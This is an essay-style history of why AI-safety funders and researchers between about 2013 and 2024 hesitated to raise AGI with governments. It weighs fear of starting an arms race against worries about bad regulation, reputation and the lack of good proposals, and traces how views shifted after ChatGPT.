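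A large harm can cancel out a grant's expected benefit even if it is unlikely. If the same grant has a 5 per cent chance of helping to start a race that does 800 units of harm, its expected net benefit is zero. A funder could therefore refuse to support a campaign aimed at governments even if it thought the campaign would very probably not cause a race. The arithmetic is the same if the harm comes from a disastrous law, so a refusal alone doesn't show which disaster the funder had in mind.

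Muehlhauser was open to approaching politicians. He began his review with a case from 1991, when the Soviet Union was breaking up and two American foundations paid experts to study what might happen to its nuclear weapons and what to do about it. Ash Carter, one of the experts, took the findings straight to the senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a bill later that year to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser said stories like this inspired his own grantmaking, though he did not mean that AI was like loose nuclear weapons or that arms control was urgent.

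Muehlhauser's review listed 37 grants made since 2015 that were at least partly for AI governance. By his rough estimates, 22 were almost entirely for that purpose, and 14 of those dated from 2020. So the number of policy grants grew quickly only at the end of the decade, although the largest had come in 2019. Muehlhauser also praised a series of AI seminars that Open Philanthropy had funded at the Wilson Center for congressional staff, officials and some members of Congress.

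By July 2021 Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other experienced people and found very little agreement, even about whether slower progress would be safer. He blamed a shortage of people with the right interests and skills, and the difficulty of designing research that could settle such questions. He thought that in a minority of cases the difficulty was partly that the research might reveal something dangerous. He did not say what, but his concern was about particular research projects rather than meeting officials. He expected technology and national security officials in the United States, China and a few other places to make many of the most important decisions. Open Philanthropy had set up a fellowship for people who wanted to work in American technology policy.

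The uncertainty remained after his review. In *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, MichaelA and MaxRa (2023) cited Muehlhauser on the lack of strategic clarity as their reason for asking 229 knowledgeable people what they thought of funding 53 possible goals. The survey ran in October and November 2022 and received 107 replies.

### Fear or lack of expertise

Open Philanthropy did discourage one kind of government work, campaigning for AI regulation. Its staff called this premature in 2015, worried about provoking regulation in 2016, and repeated the worry in 2019 when they funded the Georgetown centre. That worry is enough to explain why an applicant seeking money in 2016 for a noisy campaign for new laws could reasonably have expected a refusal. When the staff wrote about races, they were arguing for more expert advice to the people in power.

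The other reading, that Open Philanthropy wanted expertise before advocacy, fits the documents better. Karnofsky wanted credible policy institutions and Dewey wanted full-time experts. Open Philanthropy later gave more than $2.5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dafoe's former group at FHI, for research and to bring new people into the field. But it didn't always follow this order. In the same year that Dewey said nobody knew what to do, Danzig had funding to tell military audiences about technological risk. Open Philanthropy seems to have been willing to fund early outreach by someone the security establishment already trusted and who was unlikely to cause alarm.

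The race worry may have been stronger in private. Anyone who thought that talk of a race could start one had good reason not to publish the idea, so its absence from Karnofsky's essay proves little. The grant descriptions are also poor evidence of private doubts, since the recipients' staff usually reviewed them before publication. However, Dewey described the danger in a public talk, and the Georgetown description openly mentions arms races, so the organisation can't have had a firm rule against raising the subject.

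The grants are weaker evidence about AGI. Open Philanthropy explained the Georgetown grant in terms of "advanced AI" rather than its own term, "transformative AI". Muehlhauser was happy to fund people who worked on immediate problems and had no interest in transformative AI. A congressional aide could attend the seminars and read the centre's reports without hearing of an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser thought most people in AI governance found such ideas too speculative and too far beyond their planning horizon, and he attributed the general lack of interest to this rather than to fear. An adviser deciding what to put in a briefing for a busy official might well have seen them the same way.

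## How the worry became a habit of not approaching governments

An adviser might leave AGI out of a briefing for fear of starting a race or because it sounds too speculative. The omission looks the same either way, so we need people's own explanations of why they hesitated, preferably written at the time. One of the earliest such explanations dates from 2013.

### A friend's warning

While Brian Tomasik was working on *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, he mentioned the subject to a friend, who warned that if the idea of an AI arms race became widely known, governments might take it more seriously and start racing earlier, leaving less time for work on Friendly AI. Tomasik included the warning in his essay and published it anyway.

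He thought that if open discussion turned out to be too dangerous, people could promote international cooperation without explaining why, since there were plenty of other reasons for it. But his gut feeling was that talking was not very risky. Governments and filmgoers had already heard of super-powerful AI, and officials can't design inspections for a technology nobody has described to them. If governments heard about it decades in advance, they would have time to negotiate, and they would lose little by waiting while most research was public. He also found describing an arms race more persuasive than a general appeal for peace.

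He added that this friend was the only person he had ever heard complain about people discussing arms races too much in public. The worry was apparently not yet common, since someone writing on this subject had met it only once. However, he kept revising the essay until February 2016, so some of these remarks may be later than the first version.

When Tomasik's essay appeared on LessWrong, a reader quoted his line about not wanting the idea too widely known, apparently as a joke at his expense. Tomasik replied that he had asked about publishing it in two private conversations, where the general view was that sharing it on LessWrong would do more good than harm. He wasn't sure that telling governments would be bad, because it might help restrain a free-for-all among private developers, but he wanted "careful consensus" before anyone did so.

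Tomasik already treated governments as a separate audience, which people should approach only after the circle had agreed. He did not say who had to agree or how anyone would know they had, and a condition that vague can stop people from acting even if nobody refuses permission.

Participants also discussed what governments might do with AGI. One argued that two governments could negotiate and learn from repeated dealings with each other, which would be much harder for many private developers. Another answered that governments have "some really scary terminal values" (things they want for their own sake). This is a reason to keep AGI away from even a government with no rivals.

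### Keeping AGI laughable

In 2017 a LessWrong contributor went further and suggested that people who wanted more time for safety research should try to keep AGI out of the mainstream. An arms race would start sooner, the contributor argued, if the public came to believe that whoever built AGI first could take over the world. Most people associated AGI with the *Terminator* films and found it laughable, which the contributor considered useful. But the contributor was not certain that avoiding publicity was right, because publicity could also attract talented researchers and government money.

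Several replies were hostile. One reader called the argument incredibly weak and asked why political leaders who knew more about AGI would be more likely to race than to cooperate. Another doubted that people on LessWrong could change public opinion in either direction. Someone who tried to make the best case for the idea compared warning the public about AI to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema, and feared that governments would use AI risk as an excuse to take away freedoms, as they had used terrorism and drugs. The most extreme version of the proposal was to educate only AGI researchers about the danger. But its defender agreed that people might as well carry on as they were for now.

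The discussion is weak evidence of a settled norm against publicity, because participants argued about the norm openly on a public website and some had clearly never accepted it. But anyone who took secrecy very seriously would have stayed out of the discussion.

### What career advisers recommended

Career advice is a better guide to what the organisations wanted. Carrick Flynn, who had written about policy with Bostrom and Dafoe, was FHI's main recruiter and managed its AI strategy programme. On 27 September 2017 he published *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* on the Effective Altruism Forum.

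Flynn reported a wide consensus, which he shared, that it was too early to propose concrete policies beyond a few safe recommendations. Nobody knew whether to favor stricter or looser intellectual property law for machine learning, a national AI laboratory, more public money for research, or strict liability for accidents. He also thought mistakes would be hard to undo, because "it is much easier to start an arms race than to stop it" and a legislature that has just passed a law is unlikely to pass its opposite.

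Flynn gives starting an arms race as one of two examples of mistakes that are hard to reverse. But the advice depends mostly on not knowing which policies would help, so Flynn could have given it even if no state had been capable of racing.

He encouraged people to build careers in government, especially the American federal government, and to be ready to act once research had shown what to push for. There might then be only a short time to mobilise a great many people. One reader summarised the options as doing the basic research, helping to run the organisations that did it, or getting into a position of influence and waiting. Someone who chose the third option could spend years working beside officials without raising AGI. The post is now labelled as no longer endorsed.

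Miles Brundage, an FHI researcher, gave similar advice in his *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* for 80,000 Hours. He thought research would probably do more good than advocacy for the time being because there were so few good proposals to advocate, though he expected that advocacy might eventually be critical. He also recommended rising as high as possible in a government or a major AI company to have a better chance of determining policy as AI matured.

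Brundage suggested that people worried about AGI do long-term research in government, including in the defence and intelligence communities, such as at DARPA and the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, and at the White House science office, which suggests he was not determined to keep AGI from the security services. He also wanted some questions answered early, before people had fixed views and interests, because putting solutions into practice could take a long time.

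The guide presented avoiding an arms race as a problem for its readers to solve. Wiblin (2017), in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, asked whether the leading armed forces would try to use AI for strategic advantage, and whether preventing an arms race would require a treaty. These questions appeared at the top of the podcast page, so the organisation was evidently not trying to keep the idea quiet.

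In 2018, 80,000 Hours also published general advice on how people trying to do good can accidentally cause harm. The organization warned against damaging a young field's reputation and against acting alone on an idea that others had considered and rejected. These warnings apply to meeting a minister, but also to founding a charity or giving an interview.

The reasons for caution overlap, but they discourage different things and stop applying under different conditions.

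| Reason | What it mainly discourages | When it stops applying |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a race | Telling officials how powerful AGI could be | When the states that matter are already racing |
| Fear of bad regulation | Campaigning for laws | When officials understand AI well enough to write good ones |
| Reputation | Public warnings by people with little standing | When respected scientists share the concern |
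| Lack of good proposals | Asking for any particular policy | When research produces one |

Of the four reasons, only the race worry would stop a well-respected researcher with no requests to make from describing AGI to an official in private. The other three would mostly affect what the researcher recommended, how publicly, and when. Flynn and Brundage relied mainly on the lack of good proposals. Flynn also listed information, attention and reputation hazards among the subjects that needed research, so he didn't think anyone had worked out how serious they were.

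### Asking first

The unilateralist's curse, a problem described by Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, provided a theoretical reason for the habit of consulting others before acting. The problem arises when any member of a group can act for everyone. If the members make honest but imperfect judgments, the one who acts will tend to be the one who most overestimated the benefits. Tomasik cited the idea when he considered whether to discuss arms races.

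Suppose telling a government about AGI would do harm, and five people could do it. Each has an independent 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking that it would do good. If they all act on their own opinions, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one tells the government. With 20 people, the chance is 97 per cent. If the original five vote and follow the majority, the chance falls from 58 per cent to about 3 per cent.

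Consultation looks very attractive in this example, but the result depends on how the group decides. Suppose instead that telling the government would do good, and each of the five has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it would do harm. If everyone has to agree, there is a 58 per cent chance that someone blocks it. Tomasik's "careful consensus" sounds closer to this than to a majority vote, so it would have protected the group from rash optimists but given more power to members who were wrongly pessimistic.

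Consulting more people also helps less if they all make the same mistakes. Flynn thanked 12 people for commenting on drafts of his post, including Dafoe and Brundage from FHI, and Karnofsky and Muehlhauser from Open Philanthropy. He added endnotes where some of them disagreed, and warned readers not to treat any of them as endorsing the post. Still, these people read one another's work and took advice from one another, so all 12 could easily have missed a mistaken assumption they shared.

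The curse is also most serious when a single act is enough to cause the harm. A scientist who publishes the recipe for a dangerous virus can't take it back. A researcher who tells one ministry about AGI does something much less decisive, because officials may ignore the warning or ask for a report, as the American government did after Einstein's letter. The argument for restraint would be stronger against a large public campaign, but a lone optimist would find that harder to start.

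Some of the consultation took place in private documents. A LessWrong contributor heard from a source that there was a fair amount of unpublished discussion of AGI strategy and policy. Some of it was unfinished, and the writers withheld other parts because they feared the information was dangerous or worried about the unilateralist's curse. The contributor later received a small sample of these documents and was alarmed by what they had in common.

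All of them seemed to assume that a reasonable investment in research could make AGI both safe and competitive. On that assumption, the main political problem was to prevent a "race to the bottom" on safety. But technical researchers were increasingly discussing the possibility that no feasible investment would be enough, and that the world might have to stop or slow AI development. If that was true, an agreement not to cut corners would not solve the problem.

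Race dynamics therefore mattered a great deal in the private work as well, at least in this sample. But the contributor described them as the problem the researchers hoped coordination would solve, and did not report finding any advice to avoid governments. The technical researchers most likely to question the documents' shared assumption may never have seen them, because the documents were kept private.

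Another participant suggested correcting the mistake by first convincing researchers at OpenAI, FHI and Open Philanthropy, and perhaps at DeepMind and a research centre in Berkeley, who could then pass the message on to people working on governance. A newcomer to the field who wanted to know whether to approach a government would probably have asked at one of the same places. Flynn encouraged people with the right skills to contact FHI, and most others to build up their careers until the direction became clearer. Whether or not he intended it, this left a small number of senior researchers to decide when to act.

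### People who went to governments anyway

In October 2015, without waiting for a consensus on approaching governments, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke about the dangers of advanced AI at a meeting at the United Nations headquarters in New York. The audience included diplomats from several countries, so the meeting was far more open than a private conversation with a trusted official.

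In July 2017 Elon Musk went further, telling a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation and urging them to regulate it before it was too late. Musk was much more famous than anyone at MIRI or FHI, and he belonged to no group that could have stopped him. After he had spoken, a few dozen researchers could do little to keep the idea from American politicians by staying silent, though they could still hope to avoid giving it more credibility.

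Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk raised the possibility of an AI arms race directly with legislators, in evidence to a House of Lords committee on AI. In its 2018 report, the committee endorsed the centre's evidence on this, on computer security, and on technologies with both civilian and military uses. It did not go as far as recognising a risk from superintelligence, the most speculative of the dangers.

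In February 2018 Brundage, whose career guide had put research before advocacy, was the lead author of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which had 26 authors from FHI, the Cambridge centre, OpenAI and elsewhere. The report recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers to prevent AI from helping criminals, terrorists and repressive governments, but it concentrated on roughly the next five years and left AGI aside. AI researchers also campaigned openly on the military use of AI and informed international negotiations, without needing to mention superintelligence.

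It was therefore easier to talk to governments about drones or computer viruses than about AGI. That fits the race worry, because hearing about drones would not lead a government to think it could rule the world. It fits the other explanations just as well, because officials could understand these dangers, experts took them seriously, and there were practical steps to recommend.

An unpublished British policy paper from 2019 was written to raise advanced AI itself with officials, if sympathetic ones could be found. Its author wrote it as a personal project before going to work on policy for future generations. The paper borrowed from the rules for nuclear power stations and proposed an independent regulator of technical experts, a minister responsible for the risk, and a system for laboratories to report unexpected behaviour by their AI. It also recommended security clearances for DeepMind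 staff and government help to protect the company from hackers.

The author also wanted public money for safety research, and calculated that 0.1 per cent of the British research councils' £3 billion annual budget would pay for all the technical AI safety research then under way worldwide. But the author doubted that the government should formally recognise the risk yet, because the experts had not agreed that it was real. The paper recommended that academics build that agreement first.

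When the author finally posted the paper in 2022, they added some second thoughts. Guarding DeepMind now seemed a bit over the top and likely to make race dynamics worse. The author had also become worried that government funding for AI would speed up its development, and wanted any request for research money to come with restrictions. But they were still very keen on a regulator that could step in during an emergency. So the author was still willing to talk to the government, but the worry about a race had changed which policies they would propose.

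Fear of a race even gave some people a reason to seek officials out. A forum participant later recalled that the Georgetown centre funded by Open Philanthropy did a good deal of early work to correct exaggerated claims in Washington about China's progress in AI. According to this account, people involved thought that false fears among national security officials were making an arms race more likely. Another participant had a different impression of the work. But the reasoning makes sense, because officials who already fear a rival will stay afraid if people with better information keep quiet.

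### The challenges of 2022

By 2022 more people were asking why those who feared AI did so little to stop it. The blogger Scott Alexander said he heard this question more than any other when he wrote about AI safety. In *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, published that August, he imagined environmentalists and oil companies going to the same parties, and said AI safety worked the same way. He mostly defended the arrangement.

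Alexander wrote that the big fear of AI policy specialists was a race dynamic, but the danger he described was losing a race rather than starting one. He thought a campaign to shame AI companies would do most harm to those that could be shamed, which he believed were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies that cared less about safety, such as Facebook, would then take the lead. He added that American regulation strict enough to slow all of them would not affect China. He asked whether readers would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048, and admitted that he had made up the first two dates.

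The answer depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk. Suppose that a careless developer's AI would be 10 percentage points more likely to cause a disaster than a careful developer's at the same date, and that each extra year of safety research lowers the risk by two points. On these invented figures, a careless developer's AI in four years would be slightly more dangerous than a careful developer's now, but in eight years it would be safer. Alexander acknowledged that a delay of 30 years might change everything.

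Fear of losing a race is a poor reason for secrecy, because people who have it assume that their competitors have already started. It is a reason not to slow down their own side. They might happily talk to the American government about AGI, provided it didn't respond by restricting American companies.

Alexander considered asking governments for help. He imagined a coalition of trade unions, privacy campaigners and conservatives hostile to technology companies, and thought the leading companies might welcome rules that kept out smaller competitors. He thought an agreement with China would be very hard to reach. When he said so to policy specialists, they asked whether it would be harder than making superintelligence safe, and he conceded that it would not.

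He was also reluctant to make enemies of the AI companies. The companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the newest models, and young AI researchers might avoid safety work if they saw it as a campaign against their own field. These concerns about reputation and friendship would apply even without the fear of a government arms race.

When Alexander asked policy specialists what their plan was, they told him that somebody else was probably working on it, or "Maybe the plan is a secret." These answers don't establish whether a plan existed. He had the impression that the field had made few breakthroughs.

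He also pointed out that people worried about AI safety had helped found the leading AI companies. DeepMind may have hoped to avoid a race by gathering the best researchers in one place, but he thought the creation of OpenAI had probably started one between companies. Meanwhile, others concerned about AGI were worrying about a race between states.

In *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, published in December 2022, Katja Grace objected that people had dismissed the idea of slowing AI before giving it much thought. She agreed with another writer that the idea seemed to be subject to a "quasi-taboo". She cautioned that she had only one person's view of a large community, and that things might be different in Washington. Her subject was also broader than approaching governments, since researchers, companies and funders can slow AI by themselves.

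Grace collected a long list of reasons people gave her for not trying. They said that America would lose an arms race, that nobody could coordinate the whole world, that the public would never understand, and that regulators were too ignorant. She also suspected less flattering motives, such as a dislike of conflict and the hope of living long enough to enjoy what AI might bring. The list does not include the claim that warning governments would make them start a race. She was not asking specifically about governments, but if that claim had been the main source of the reluctance around her, it would probably have come up.

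She thought people were too quick to assume that an AI race was a prisoner's dilemma. In one of her games, building AI costs one unit and brings a 50 per cent chance of a disaster in which each side loses 10 units. If there is no disaster, a side that builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Building alone is then worth −1 on average, so a side that trusts its rival not to build should hold back. But if the rival builds, building is worth −6 and holding back −10, so it should build too. This is a trust dilemma of the kind that Katzke and Futerman later described. With these payoffs, it becomes a prisoner's dilemma only if the risk of disaster is below 45 per cent.

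Racing can also be a mistake when the danger is small. In one of Grace's examples, an AGI made without safety work has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and the rival puts all its effort into speed. A player who puts all its effort into safety has no chance of winning, but half of its safety work carries over to the rival, and in her model this is worth more than the lost chance of winning. Grace called her models flawed and argued only that the case for racing was much less obvious than people thought.

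She was less worried than Karnofsky had been about clumsy regulation. She argued that governments that regulate badly usually slow things down, which is acceptable to someone who wants AI to slow down. But speeding up a particular technology may require understanding it well. This would also make ignorant officials less dangerous in an arms race, though a rich government can hire experts.

Grace also disputed that only intellectuals could understand AI risk. She had discussed it with drivers, a make-up artist and her therapist without much difficulty. In a survey, the median machine-learning researcher seemed to put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 per cent. She had written to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia. About a hundred replied, and she found them similar to their American colleagues. If China was the only reason America would not slow down, she suggested,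 somebody could explain to people in China that they were in a good position to propose a mutual slowdown.

Her critics thought she had underestimated the resistance. One respondent wrote that most AI companies and their staff did not take the risk very seriously, so they were unlikely to give up large profits because of it. It would be easier to persuade them to let outsiders test their models or to pay for research that might demonstrate the danger. The respondent thought governments also needed more convincing evidence, and that campaigners who overestimated their support would ask for the wrong things.

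The same respondent described how an intelligent person could hear the whole argument and still want to race. Someone who thinks that AI is unlikely to turn on humanity may be more afraid of a permanent Chinese dictatorship if the democracies stop. The respondent cited Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the American government's AI commission, as someone who made a similar argument publicly. Another reader asked whether it was true that the American government would speed AI up rather than accept a slowdown.

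Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, objected on technical grounds. If developers paused while computers kept getting faster, they might later make a much bigger jump than if they had continued steadily, which might make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over. None of these critics told Grace she should have kept quiet.

### Testimony after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Soon afterwards, a writer planning a popular book about uncontrollable AI got a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum that expressed the race worry more strongly than almost anything from earlier years. The respondent urged the writer not to publish before talking to people in industry and government. Very few people at an AI conference two months earlier had heard of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and the respondent inferred that policymakers also still had no idea what was happening.

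The respondent believed this ignorance was keeping spending down. The largest AI training runs probably cost no more than $200 million, while even France could afford $50 billion, or 250 times as much. The respondent thought there was a 50 per cent chance that Emmanuel Macron would already be racing if he deeply understood AGI.

Emphasising the danger would not necessarily help. A government mainly afraid of misuse would want to get AGI before China did. A government afraid of accidents might still race, because it would think itself more careful than its rivals. The respondent therefore advised the writer to address scientists rather than the public.

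The writer answered that progress in AI, not public discussion of its dangers, attracted governments, and that scientists could not be addressed separately because journalists read their papers. It had probably been too late to hide the idea since *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The writer planned to publish, but promised to show the English version to people in AI safety first.

After ChatGPT's release, others decided that silence was pointless. In 2023 a forum author recalled having been "slightly against" talking to governments about AGI, for fear that they would invest in it and bring it closer. The race that followed ChatGPT had completely changed the author's mind, and talking to governments now seemed one of the best options left. This is direct testimony that the worry kept at least one person from wanting to approach officials. But the objection had been slight, and the author does not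 seem to have had any plans to meet officials.

MIRI also changed its strategy. In January 2024 it said it was putting policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it had concluded that the research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It hoped for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. This explains why MIRI turned to governments in the 2020s, but doesn't show why it hadn't done so earlier. It could have feared starting an arms race, or merely thought mathematics was a better use of its time.

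Connor Leahy and his co-author Gabe gave a harsher explanation for people's caution. They accused many people in AI safety of privately believing that all progress towards AGI should stop, while publicly supporting milder policies to keep their influence, and called this "lying for personal gain". They also said that people lower down in the community copied the behaviour of leaders and funders, so a habit could spread without anybody giving instructions.

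Readers objected that supporting a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it has a better chance. Others doubted that most of the people accused held the extreme view. The dispute was about how companies and campaigners behaved once AI risk had become a political subject, so it is poor evidence of anyone's motives in 2013 or 2017. But it does point to a motive that people would be slow to admit, which is the wish to avoid an awkward conversation with a minister. A researcher who stays silent for that reason can easily come to believe that the silence is protecting the world.

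Memory may distort the later accounts in other ways. After ChatGPT's release, "I was afraid of starting a race" was a more respectable reason for past inaction than "I didn't think anyone would listen" or "it never occurred to me". Forum posts are also likely to overrepresent people who changed their minds, because those who had always been willing to talk to officials had no change to explain, and those who still believed in silence had good reason not to write about it. The posts may also leave out successful private approaches, since advisers who want to keep an official's trust do not usually describe their meetings online.

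A survey from before November 2022 would be much better evidence if respondents had reported whether they had ever decided against raising AGI with an official, and which of several reasons had mattered most. The more than 200 knowledgeable people surveyed that autumn answered questions about the value of funding various policy goals. Someone could have rated work with governments highly without ever having mentioned AGI to one.
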